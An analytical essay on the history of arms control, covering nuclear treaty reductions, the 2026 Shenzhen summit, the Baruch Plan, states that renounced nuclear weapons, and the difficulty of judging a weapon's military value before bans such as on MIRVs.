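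According to declassified figures, the American stockpile fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to 11,000 in the autumn of 1994, shortly before START I entered into force. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps a week later. They signed no treaty on these steps and arranged no inspections. The stockpile fell steeply again between 2003 and 2007, from about 10,000 to 5,700, mostly because President George W. Bush decided to cut the reserve, which the Moscow Treaty did not limit. These two periods account for about three-quarters of the American decline since 1986.

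New START required smaller cuts than one might expect from its limits. When the parties first exchanged data in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already below the ceiling it had seven years to meet. The United States declared 1,800.

The treaties probably mattered more for long-range missiles and bombers than for total warheads. START I had an effect even before it entered into force, because both governments had begun removing forces it would eliminate. Inspectors could later confirm that each side was making cuts, and a state that has blown up its silos needs years to replace them. Even without a treaty, Russia would have lost many old missiles for lack of money, but Washington would have had less reason to cut its own forces and less evidence that the Russian cuts were real.

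Most of the fall in total warheads seems to have come from the end of the Cold War, which fits the claim about military value. An extra thousand warheads were worth much less to the American and Russian governments once they no longer expected to fight each other. Each got rid of warheads it no longer needed but kept enough to destroy the other country several times over.

### The end of New START and the meeting in Shenzhen

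Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to Republic World's *Trump Rejects Putin's Proposal to Continue Nuclear Limits After New Start Expiry* (2026). Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same.

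President Trump rejected the offer when the treaty expired. He called New START badly negotiated, accused Russia of grossly violating it and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to Geo News' *Trump REJECTS Putin's proposal, calls for fresh nuclear framework*. He wanted China in the new treaty. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to an extension: Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal might be too small given China's nuclear build-up.

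It is unclear whether the United States and Russia reached an informal agreement. Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks continued, in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that there were no unofficial understandings and no talks. If there was a deal, it ran out in August without a successor.

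The United States and Russia can both exceed the old caps without building new missiles, by returning stored warheads to missiles that carry fewer than they can hold. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to do this and to convert some aircraft back to nuclear use, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti.

China refuses to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear arms. It has about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the other two, or more than 5,000 each including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* describes China's long-standing position that the other two must make large cuts before it accepts any limit.

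Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reuters, in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not mention a treaty. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, likewise found no specific reductions and no timetable for negotiations, although Trump's stated goal had been denuclearisation.

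Kang reports that Xi called at the meeting for the prohibition and destruction of all nuclear weapons. That call put little constraint on China because nobody expects abolition soon, whereas a cap would restrict missiles that China is building now. Trump was blunter about abolition: "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

### Countable units and agreed ratios

Finding one banned missile was enough to prove a breach of the INF Treaty, but an inspector verifying a cap has to know how many weapons there are in total, so the parties need a unit they can count.

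Battleships were nearly ideal for limits because they were easy to define and count. The treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand defines a capital ship as a warship, other than a carrier, that weighs more than 10,000 tons or has guns larger than 8 inches. Weight was harder to check. Italy built cruisers well over their limit and misreported their tonnage. Britain exploited a rule that excluded fuel and spare boiler water from a ship's official weight. Its designers protected the *Nelson* class against torpedoes with a layer of water that didn't count because the boilers could also use it.

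Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. START I therefore assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, inspectors could pick a missile and count the covered objects on its front end. The treaty also counted each bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The Moscow Treaty did not properly define a deployed warhead, and its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire.

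Parties to a cap also have to agree on how many weapons each side may have. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers, partly because the United States had more bombers and more warheads. Many senators still disliked the unequal numbers, and Congress passed a resolution by Senator Henry Jackson asking that future treaties not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. Every later agreement in the table set the same limits for both sides.

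Equal limits are much harder to arrange among three countries than between two. Some American strategists want a force that can deal with Russia and China at once. If that means having at least as many warheads as both combined, and Russia insists on having at least as many as the United States, both demands can be met only if China has none. One of the governments would have to ask for less. Britain did that in 1922, when it accepted equality with the American navy after aiming for decades to match the next two navies combined.

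A ratio also goes out of date as the parties' strength changes. Finke compared the exit terms of START, the Washington treaty and other agreements, and found that none specified conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with what happens when one party wants to leave. The Pentagon has projected that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. With that many, China could hope for terms closer to equality than Japan got in 1922, but it would also have a larger force to put under the cap.

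## The failed Baruch Plan and the states that gave up nuclear weapons anyway

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over abolishing nuclear weapons before they agreed to limit them. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, probably fewer than twenty. Under the Baruch Plan, it offered to give them up if an international body took control of atomic energy, but talks on the plan had failed by the end of the year. Yet most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons since then have not, and a few have given up bombs or bomb programmes they already had. Anyone who thinks that states renounce only weapons of little use has to explain these decisions.

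### An international owner for dangerous activities

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who had run a large federal power authority, was their chairman, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the best-known physicist among them. Historians call their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

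The consultants did not think that inspectors alone could stop a country from making bombs. They proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery and plant that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could still do research and run power stations, using material that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. (The consultants believed this was possible, but it isn't.)

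Inspection would then be easier, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would be a breach, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. The ban on intermediate-range missiles had the same advantage forty years later.

The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would have a large head start. In the two-state game, this would keep L small. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, but the report set no date for it to stop making bombs.

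### Baruch's additions and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added punishments and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape them.

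In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June, Baruch (1946) said that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working and the punishments were in place. He said that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed more than words to reassure it.

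Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. Its parties would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would have six months to pass laws punishing violators. The veto would stay. Gromyko was still arguing at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) that it made no sense to set up controls on atomic weapons before deciding to ban them.

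The Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted for it, none against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to *1946*, a reprinted New York Herald Tribune article (Kihss, 1946). The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the plan went no further.

### What the bomb was worth in 1946

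Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. One was how much each government wanted the bomb. According to the US Energy Department's history on OSTI, the United States was sending its soldiers home while a large Soviet army stayed in Europe, and it would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Many officials also expected the bomb to help them in diplomacy. Byrnes had been one of them, but he came to support international control late in 1945 after finding that the bomb did not make Soviet negotiators more pliable. His change of mind is what one would expect if the military-value claim is right.

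How long officials expected the American monopoly to last probably mattered as much as what they thought it was worth. The earlier condition for restraint applies to keeping a monopoly as well as to cheating, if k is the number of years the monopoly has left. For example, if A is 2, C is 1, d is 0.9 and an agreement would hold, giving up the bomb is the better choice with three years of monopoly left but not with ten.

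An American war plan of the time assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and the high-grade uranium it needed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, quotes Gromyko's view forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". This is one man's recollection, but it is consistent with the fact that Stalin never slowed the programme during the negotiations.

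At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko argued that if civilised countries could agree to ban poison gas, a ban on atomic weapons should face even fewer obstacles, because they were a greater danger to civilians. According to the military-value claim, he had this backwards. Governments found gas easier to give up because they expected it to be less useful in war.

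### The order of steps, inspection and good faith

Even governments that wanted a deal would have struggled to agree on who should go first. Baruch's plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have given up both while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked away after the survey having given up very little. Gromyko's order of steps had the opposite fault, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had checked what the Soviet Union was building.

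Schelling's advice to divide a large exchange into small ones would have helped less here than usual, because the Soviet Union would have been giving up secrets, which it could not have taken back if the United States had stopped halfway.

Inspection was another obstacle. The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called Gromyko's draft "thoroughly disingenuous" and thought it was meant to obscure what he considered the basic issue, inspection. That November, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto, and historians doubt that Stalin would have let foreign inspectors travel around the Soviet Union.

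He had a military reason to refuse. Inspectors would have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, and several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. This was an unusually severe case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which monitoring good enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack.

The dispute over the veto probably mattered much less than the time spent on it suggests. Delegates were privately calling Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic" on the day he spoke, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and Wallace both thought the issue was irrelevant because the real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which other countries could threaten with or without a vote.

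There is also good reason to doubt that either government was negotiating sincerely by the summer of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Truman administration had by then given up hope and kept talking for propaganda, and that the Soviet government was doing the same while trying to learn about the American programme. Holloway warns that Stalin's careful attention to the talks does not show that he wanted an agreement. Oppenheimer and the other consultants seem to have believed in their plan, but they had no power to make either government accept it.

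These explanations are hard to separate using 1946 alone, because the two sides differed in so many ways at once. By 1991 neither side had a monopoly to give up and each was admitting the other's inspectors, yet both kept thousands of warheads. This suggests that the weapons' value was the more lasting cause. The evidence is not conclusive, because other countries also had the bomb by then, and verifying that a country has no warheads is harder than verifying that it has stayed under a cap.

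### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine, though many more countries could have built nuclear weapons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is part of the reason. It recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let IAEA inspectors check that they are not diverting material from civilian plants. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise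 to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined but announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

The Baruch Plan would have applied the same rules to every country. The NPT succeeded partly because it set no date by which the strongest powers had to disarm. Most of the other parties had no plan to build a bomb, so their membership does not test the claim about military value. Countries that had nuclear weapons or a programme to build them, and a reason to want them, are more informative cases.

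### Sweden and South Korea

Sweden was neutral in the Cold War and expected any attack to come from the Soviet Union across the Baltic. Its defence research agency began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander publicly asked for them. Planners considered about 100 small warheads, which they hoped could destroy an invasion fleet and the ports it would sail from.

Sweden's ruling Social Democrats were split, and in the late 1950s parliament officially limited the work to research on protection against nuclear attack. The armed forces then began to have doubts too, because a bomb programme would have taken money from aircraft and ships, and by the mid-1960s senior officers had largely stopped asking for one. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. The United States had discouraged the programme, partly by selling Sweden nuclear technology and fuel on condition that it use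 them only for civilian purposes. In a 1960 policy paper, the United States also envisaged helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, though historians disagree about how far Swedish leaders relied on that.

South Korea had a more pressing need for nuclear weapons. It faced a hostile North with a larger army, and in 1971 President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions that helped defend it. President Park Chung-hee then started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

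Washington found out and threatened to withhold financing for South Korea's nuclear power stations and to reconsider the whole alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French plant early the next year. It kept American troops and the protection of American nuclear weapons. Interest in a South Korean bomb has revived whenever that protection looked doubtful. In 2023, after North Korea had built its own arsenal, the United States offered Seoul regular consultation on nuclear planning in return for a renewed commitment to the NPT.

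### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. Its white-minority government secretly built six uranium bombs during the late 1970s and 1980s, while Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in nearby Angola. If an invasion threatened, officials planned to tell Western governments about the bombs, and test one if necessary, in the hope that the United States would step in. They did not plan to use the bombs in battle.

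In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw from Angola. F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa the next year and ordered its nuclear bombs dismantled, and the country joined the NPT in July 1991. Nobody had offered it an alliance. De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation and said the threat had passed. Some historians suspect that his government also did not want to leave the bombs to a future government led by the African National Congress.

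Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, more than Britain, France and China combined, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine could perhaps have gained control of the warheads in time, since its factories had built many of the missiles, but it had no plant for making new warheads, and Russia might have attacked to stop it.

The United States and Russia made clear that Ukraine would face isolation if it kept the weapons. In return for giving them up, Ukraine received reactor fuel to make up for the uranium in the warheads and hundreds of millions of dollars in American aid. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

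The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, which makes his argument look better than it did to most people at the time. It is much less certain that Ukraine could have kept the weapons long enough for them to protect it.

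### Protection, threats and payment in place of low value

An outside power can change the sums in the two-state game. Let g be what it gives a state each year for going without the weapon, such as military protection, and let p be the yearly penalty it imposes once it catches the state with one. A cheat keeps g until the others respond, then loses it and pays p as well as C. The condition for restraint becomes:

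d^k ≥ A/(A + C + g + p)

If g + p = 9, the d needed for a weapon with A = 20, C = 1 and k = 1 falls from 0.95 to 0.67. Outside help can even make a bargain possible when C is negative and the two rivals could never reach one alone, as long as g and p together exceed what the state would gain from both sides having the weapon.

For South Korea, g was large and continued year after year, and the United States could withdraw it if the programme resumed. Most of Ukraine's compensation was one-time. After the warheads were gone, Ukraine depended on Russia's promise and had no means of its own to punish Russia for breaking it.

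South Africa is weak evidence against the strong form of the military-value claim, because its bombs had lost most of their purpose before de Klerk scrapped them. So is Sweden, whose officers had lowered their rating of the bomb before the government signed. South Korea is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim. A defender could say that American nuclear weapons already served the same purpose, so a South Korean bomb would have added little. But Park began the programme because he doubted American protection, and he stopped under a threat to remove what was left of it. The threat gave him more to lose by building the bomb, but did not make the bomb any less useful against the North. Ukraine gave up weapons of uncertain value, under pressure and for payment.

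One could defend the strong form by subtracting every threat and payment from a weapon's "military value", but it would then mean only that states give up weapons they would rather not keep. The weak form does not need this redefinition. A state may give up a weapon it wants if a more powerful state protects, pays or frightens it enough.

Even alliances and sanctions often fail to keep states from building nuclear weapons. Britain and France built them despite having the same American alliance as West Germany, which built none. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Sanctions did not stop Pakistan or North Korea.

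The method also requires a more powerful state to apply it. In 1946 no country could have protected the United States in exchange for its bombs, or forced it to give them up. The Soviet Union was weaker and faced the threat of American bombs, so Stalin set out to build his own as fast as he could.

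## Judging a weapon's value before it matures

When American and Soviet diplomats argued over the atomic bomb in 1946, they knew what it had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments usually know much less about a new weapon when they decide whether to restrain it, and they act on the value they perceive. A weapon that proves decisive thirty years after a ban is therefore not a counterexample to the military-value claim if the governments that signed the ban thought it had little military value.

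Estimates of a weapon's military value are least reliable before it enters service, when a ban would cause the least disruption because no regiment has trained with it and no factory depends on orders for it. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

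Uncertainty about who will master a weapon first can also help states agree to ban it. Suppose two states are equally likely to be first, and that while only one has the weapon, it gains 2 units a year and the other loses 3. Before anyone knows who will lead, each state expects to lose half a unit a year on average, so both would prefer a ban. Once one is clearly ahead, it expects to gain 2 units a year, and its only reason to stop is the prospect of its rival catching up.

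### Balloons, bombers and submarines

The Hague conference of 1899 banned the dropping of explosives from balloons, but only for five years. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, proposed the time limit. Nobody could steer the balloons of the day, so their bombs would have fallen on bystanders. Crozier thought that later aircraft might be accurate enough to strike at decisive points, shorten battles and so save lives.

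By 1907, when the powers discussed renewing the ban, aeroplanes and steerable airships were flying. France, Germany and Italy had made good progress with them and declined to renew the ban. Britain had stayed out of it in 1899, when some of its soldiers hoped better weapons would make up for a small army. It now supported renewal because aircraft might threaten an island that relied on its navy. On 1 November 1911 an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, dropped four small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya in the first bombing raid by aeroplane.

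Crozier was right that aircraft would become valuable but wrong about the reason. A 1941 British study of photographs taken during night raids found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The air force turned to bombing whole cities partly because it could hit little else. The Hague delegates of 1907 had also forbidden the bombardment of undefended towns by any means. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, they did not foresee how futile defending against air attack would be, and a rule that depended on whether a town was defended made little sense once bombers could fly over the defences.

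The British government misjudged how Germany would use submarines. Early in 1914 Admiral John Fisher, a former head of the Royal Navy, predicted that German submarines would sink merchant ships without warning because they had no room for prisoners. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, replied that he did not believe "this would ever be done by a civilised Power". German submarines sank about 5,000 merchant ships in the war that followed.

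The London Naval Treaty of 1930 reaffirmed the old rule that a submarine had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as safe only if conditions were good enough and land or another ship was nearby. These rules had no expiry date. The parties restated them in a 1936 protocol that any country could join, and Germany joined within weeks.

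By then the Royal Navy thought that sonar had largely solved the problem. Its staff wrote in 1937 that submarines should never again be able to threaten Britain as they had in 1917. Germany's naval leaders also preferred big surface ships, and they had only 57 submarines when war began. On the first day of the war with Britain, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, against orders. By August 1940 Germany had lifted its remaining restrictions around Britain, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Governments had agreed to the rules of 1930 and 1936 after seeing what submarines did in the First World War, but that experience had not given them a reliable estimate of what the weapon would be worth in the next war.

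### Vannevar Bush on long-range rockets

In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb would be impossible for many years. "I think we can leave that out of our thinking," he said. The American air force cancelled its main project for such a missile in 1947 to save money. The Soviet Union successfully flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957.

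Bush had good grounds for doubt. The German V-2, the best rocket of the war, flew about 200 miles and often missed by several. But he did not foresee the hydrogen bomb, which was so powerful that a missile could miss by a few miles and still destroy a city. In February 1954 a panel under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the air force that the new bombs made an intercontinental missile practical, and the project soon became a top priority. The rocket's value rose so fast because of progress on a different weapon, so somebody who studied only rockets would probably not have seen the change coming.

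In January 1957 the United States proposed at the United Nations that inspectors monitor tests of long-range missiles. The Soviet Union first flew one successfully seven months later. In 1947, a ban on such tests would not have deprived either side of anything its commanders were counting on, but neither government saw much need for one.

### The failure to ban multiple warheads

In the 1960s American engineers found a way to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The device is called a MIRV, short for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle. President Johnson approved the programme in January 1965 to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and to add warheads cheaply.

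MIRVs give an advantage to whoever fires first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker would use its whole force to destroy half of the enemy's. With three on each, it could attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve.

A ban would have been easiest to check before either side had finished testing. American satellites and radars could probably detect a test in which one missile released several warheads, but they could not count the warheads on a missile in its silo.

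*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses American archives to trace how the chance to ban MIRVs passed. In January 1967 State Department experts proposed banning tests of any new strategic weapon, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, also opposed the MIRV programme, because he expected the Soviet Union to copy it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that a ban would need inspectors on the ground. Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seem to have been willing to accept a ban, but they kept quiet to avoid a fight with the military. The Joint Chiefs approved an American negotiating position only after the first MIRV test, on 16 August 1968. Days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not start.

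Under Nixon, the main advocate of a ban was Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In 1969 he proposed that both sides "stop where we are", with no additional missile launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads to each of its large SS-9 missiles. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American silo. For a time even Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, agreed that a ban was in the American interest. The Joint Chiefs objected that a pause in testing "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary".

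Nixon forbade Smith to put the proposal to the Soviet delegation. He told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue on which he really wanted to stand firm. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki the next month, neither delegation raised the subject.

But Congress was pressing for a ban on MIRVs, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected Moscow to refuse. The offer banned testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet delegation offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing, with no inspectors. The United States had already tested its MIRVs for more than a year and a half, so the American offer would have stopped the Soviet Union before it caught up. The Soviet offer would have let Soviet engineers go on testing while preventing the Americans from deploying what they had.

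The United States began deploying MIRVs that year, and the SALT I agreement of May 1972 left them out. According to a White House letter of the time, the missiles allowed under the agreement would carry about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. Kissinger told senators that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* reports that the two arsenals grew by 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I.

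At Vladivostok in November 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in outline to let each side have 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) dates Kissinger's briefing to reporters to 3 December. Looking back to 1969 and 1970, he told them, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". He later complained in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the SALT I debate had almost totally obscured the effect of multiple warheads.

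### Whether Washington misjudged or gambled

In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the arms control historian Michael Krepon argues that everyone involved knew MIRVs would mean many more warheads and more vulnerable silos, and accepted this to keep their freedom of action. He rejects the view, suggested by Kissinger's remark, that they made an honest mistake about the weapon. The Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and Laird later wrote that MIRVs were the only affordable answer while Congress was hostile to military spending.

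Krepon is right that officials foresaw the danger, since Smith's agency had quantified it in 1969, but Kieninger thinks that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged the speed of the Soviet programme. As with the atomic monopoly, the mistake was about k, the length of the lead. A government with a d of 0.9 that expects to have a weapon alone for eight years will refuse a ban if its yearly gain in that time is more than about three-quarters of its yearly loss afterwards. If it expects only four years, which is roughly what the United States got, the yearly gain has to be more than about 1.9 times the yearly loss. A government can therefore judge a weapon's performance correctly and still overrate the weapon by expecting too long a lead.

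American officials later made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet missiles. Some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union up to 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, but it ended up with fewer than half as many. A history published by the U.S. Department of Defense says that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Pavel Podvig studied Soviet records for *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) and found that the Soviet missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to do this.

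Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a ban, because Washington never made a serious offer. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I, but he doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept a ban and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. There is also disagreement about whether the chance ended in 1970. Potter (1977) called it a myth that a verifiable ban was no longer possible. START II, signed in 1993, gives his view some support, since its ban on land-based MIRVs would have included inspections. By then, however, each side had spent two decades building its land-based force around MIRVs.

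### Radioactive dust, a weapon that disappointed

Governments have also expected too much of a weapon. In May 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences listed the possible military uses of nuclear fission. Its list began with scattering radioactive material over enemy territory, ahead of the atomic bomb. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, American officers secretly prepared Geiger counters in case Germany had laid such material on the beaches. In 1948 a UN commission classed radioactive weapons as weapons of mass destruction, alongside atomic, chemical and biological ones.

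Between 1949 and the early 1950s the US Army tested bombs filled with radioactive tantalum at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. *Death Dust* (2020), by Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter, describes the programme. The tantalum was hard to store because it loses half its radioactivity in about four months. Making it in quantity would have taken up reactors that the government wanted for plutonium, and anyone handling it needed heavy shielding. The army gave up the programme in the mid-1950s, when fallout from hydrogen bombs could already contaminate far larger areas. The Soviet Union also ran trials but never fielded the weapon.

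In 1948, a proposal to ban radiological weapons would have met the objection that armies wanted them, but ten years later that objection no longer applied. When the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a joint draft treaty in 1979, other governments wanted it to cover attacks on nuclear power stations as well, and the draft never became a treaty. The weapons' low military value made a ban easy for the two powers to accept, but it also meant that no government was in a hurry to conclude one.

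### A measure of forecasting accuracy

A handful of famous mistakes is weak evidence of how often forecasters are wrong. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018), both scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, tried to measure their error rate. They searched for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020. They chose five, including a magazine article, a think tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer, and extracted 81 forecasts about land warfare.

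Ten senior army scientists then used published information to judge the forecasts. A forecast scored 1 if, anywhere in the world, the technology had passed its tests as a complete system, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. A forecast that had failed entirely scored 0, and some scored in between. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the specialists. The average score was 0.76.

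| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons that hit targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons that hit targets in view | 0.50 |

The first three kinds, which deal mainly with information, averaged 0.87, and the other four averaged 0.65. Richard Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications came true, compared with less than half in every other field.

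The average of 0.76 probably overstates how accurate the forecasts were. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' own caveats. Some forecasts were also easy, such as one that a drone would carry a laser to mark targets, which an American drone already did in 1999. Others contradicted each other. One forecaster expected laser weapons on aircraft and another expected none, so one of them was bound to be right. A stricter 2013 study by Shannon Fye and colleagues, which required events to happen close to the predicted date, found that only 14 per cent of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded.

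Kott and Perconti consider it a more serious weakness that they did not count the technologies nobody predicted. For arms control, another problem is that they asked whether a technology would exist and deliberately left out how much difference it made, because that depends on whether a war breaks out and against whom. A prediction that submarines would exist in 1937 would have received a perfect score, but the Royal Navy was still wrong about what they could do. A good record in predicting inventions is therefore weak evidence that governments can predict military value.

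### Whether to ban early or wait

One policy that follows from this is to ban a weapon early, before armies rely on it or anyone knows who will lead. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents a new initiative of this kind, whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit later ones.

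The opposite policy is to wait until the weapon's effects are known. At The Hague in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan opposed the ban on gas shells because nobody had yet developed one, so nobody could show that it was crueller than other weapons. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made a related case for letting standards grow gradually as the machines develop. Early rules often misdescribe the weapon, as the gas rule did by covering shells but not canisters.

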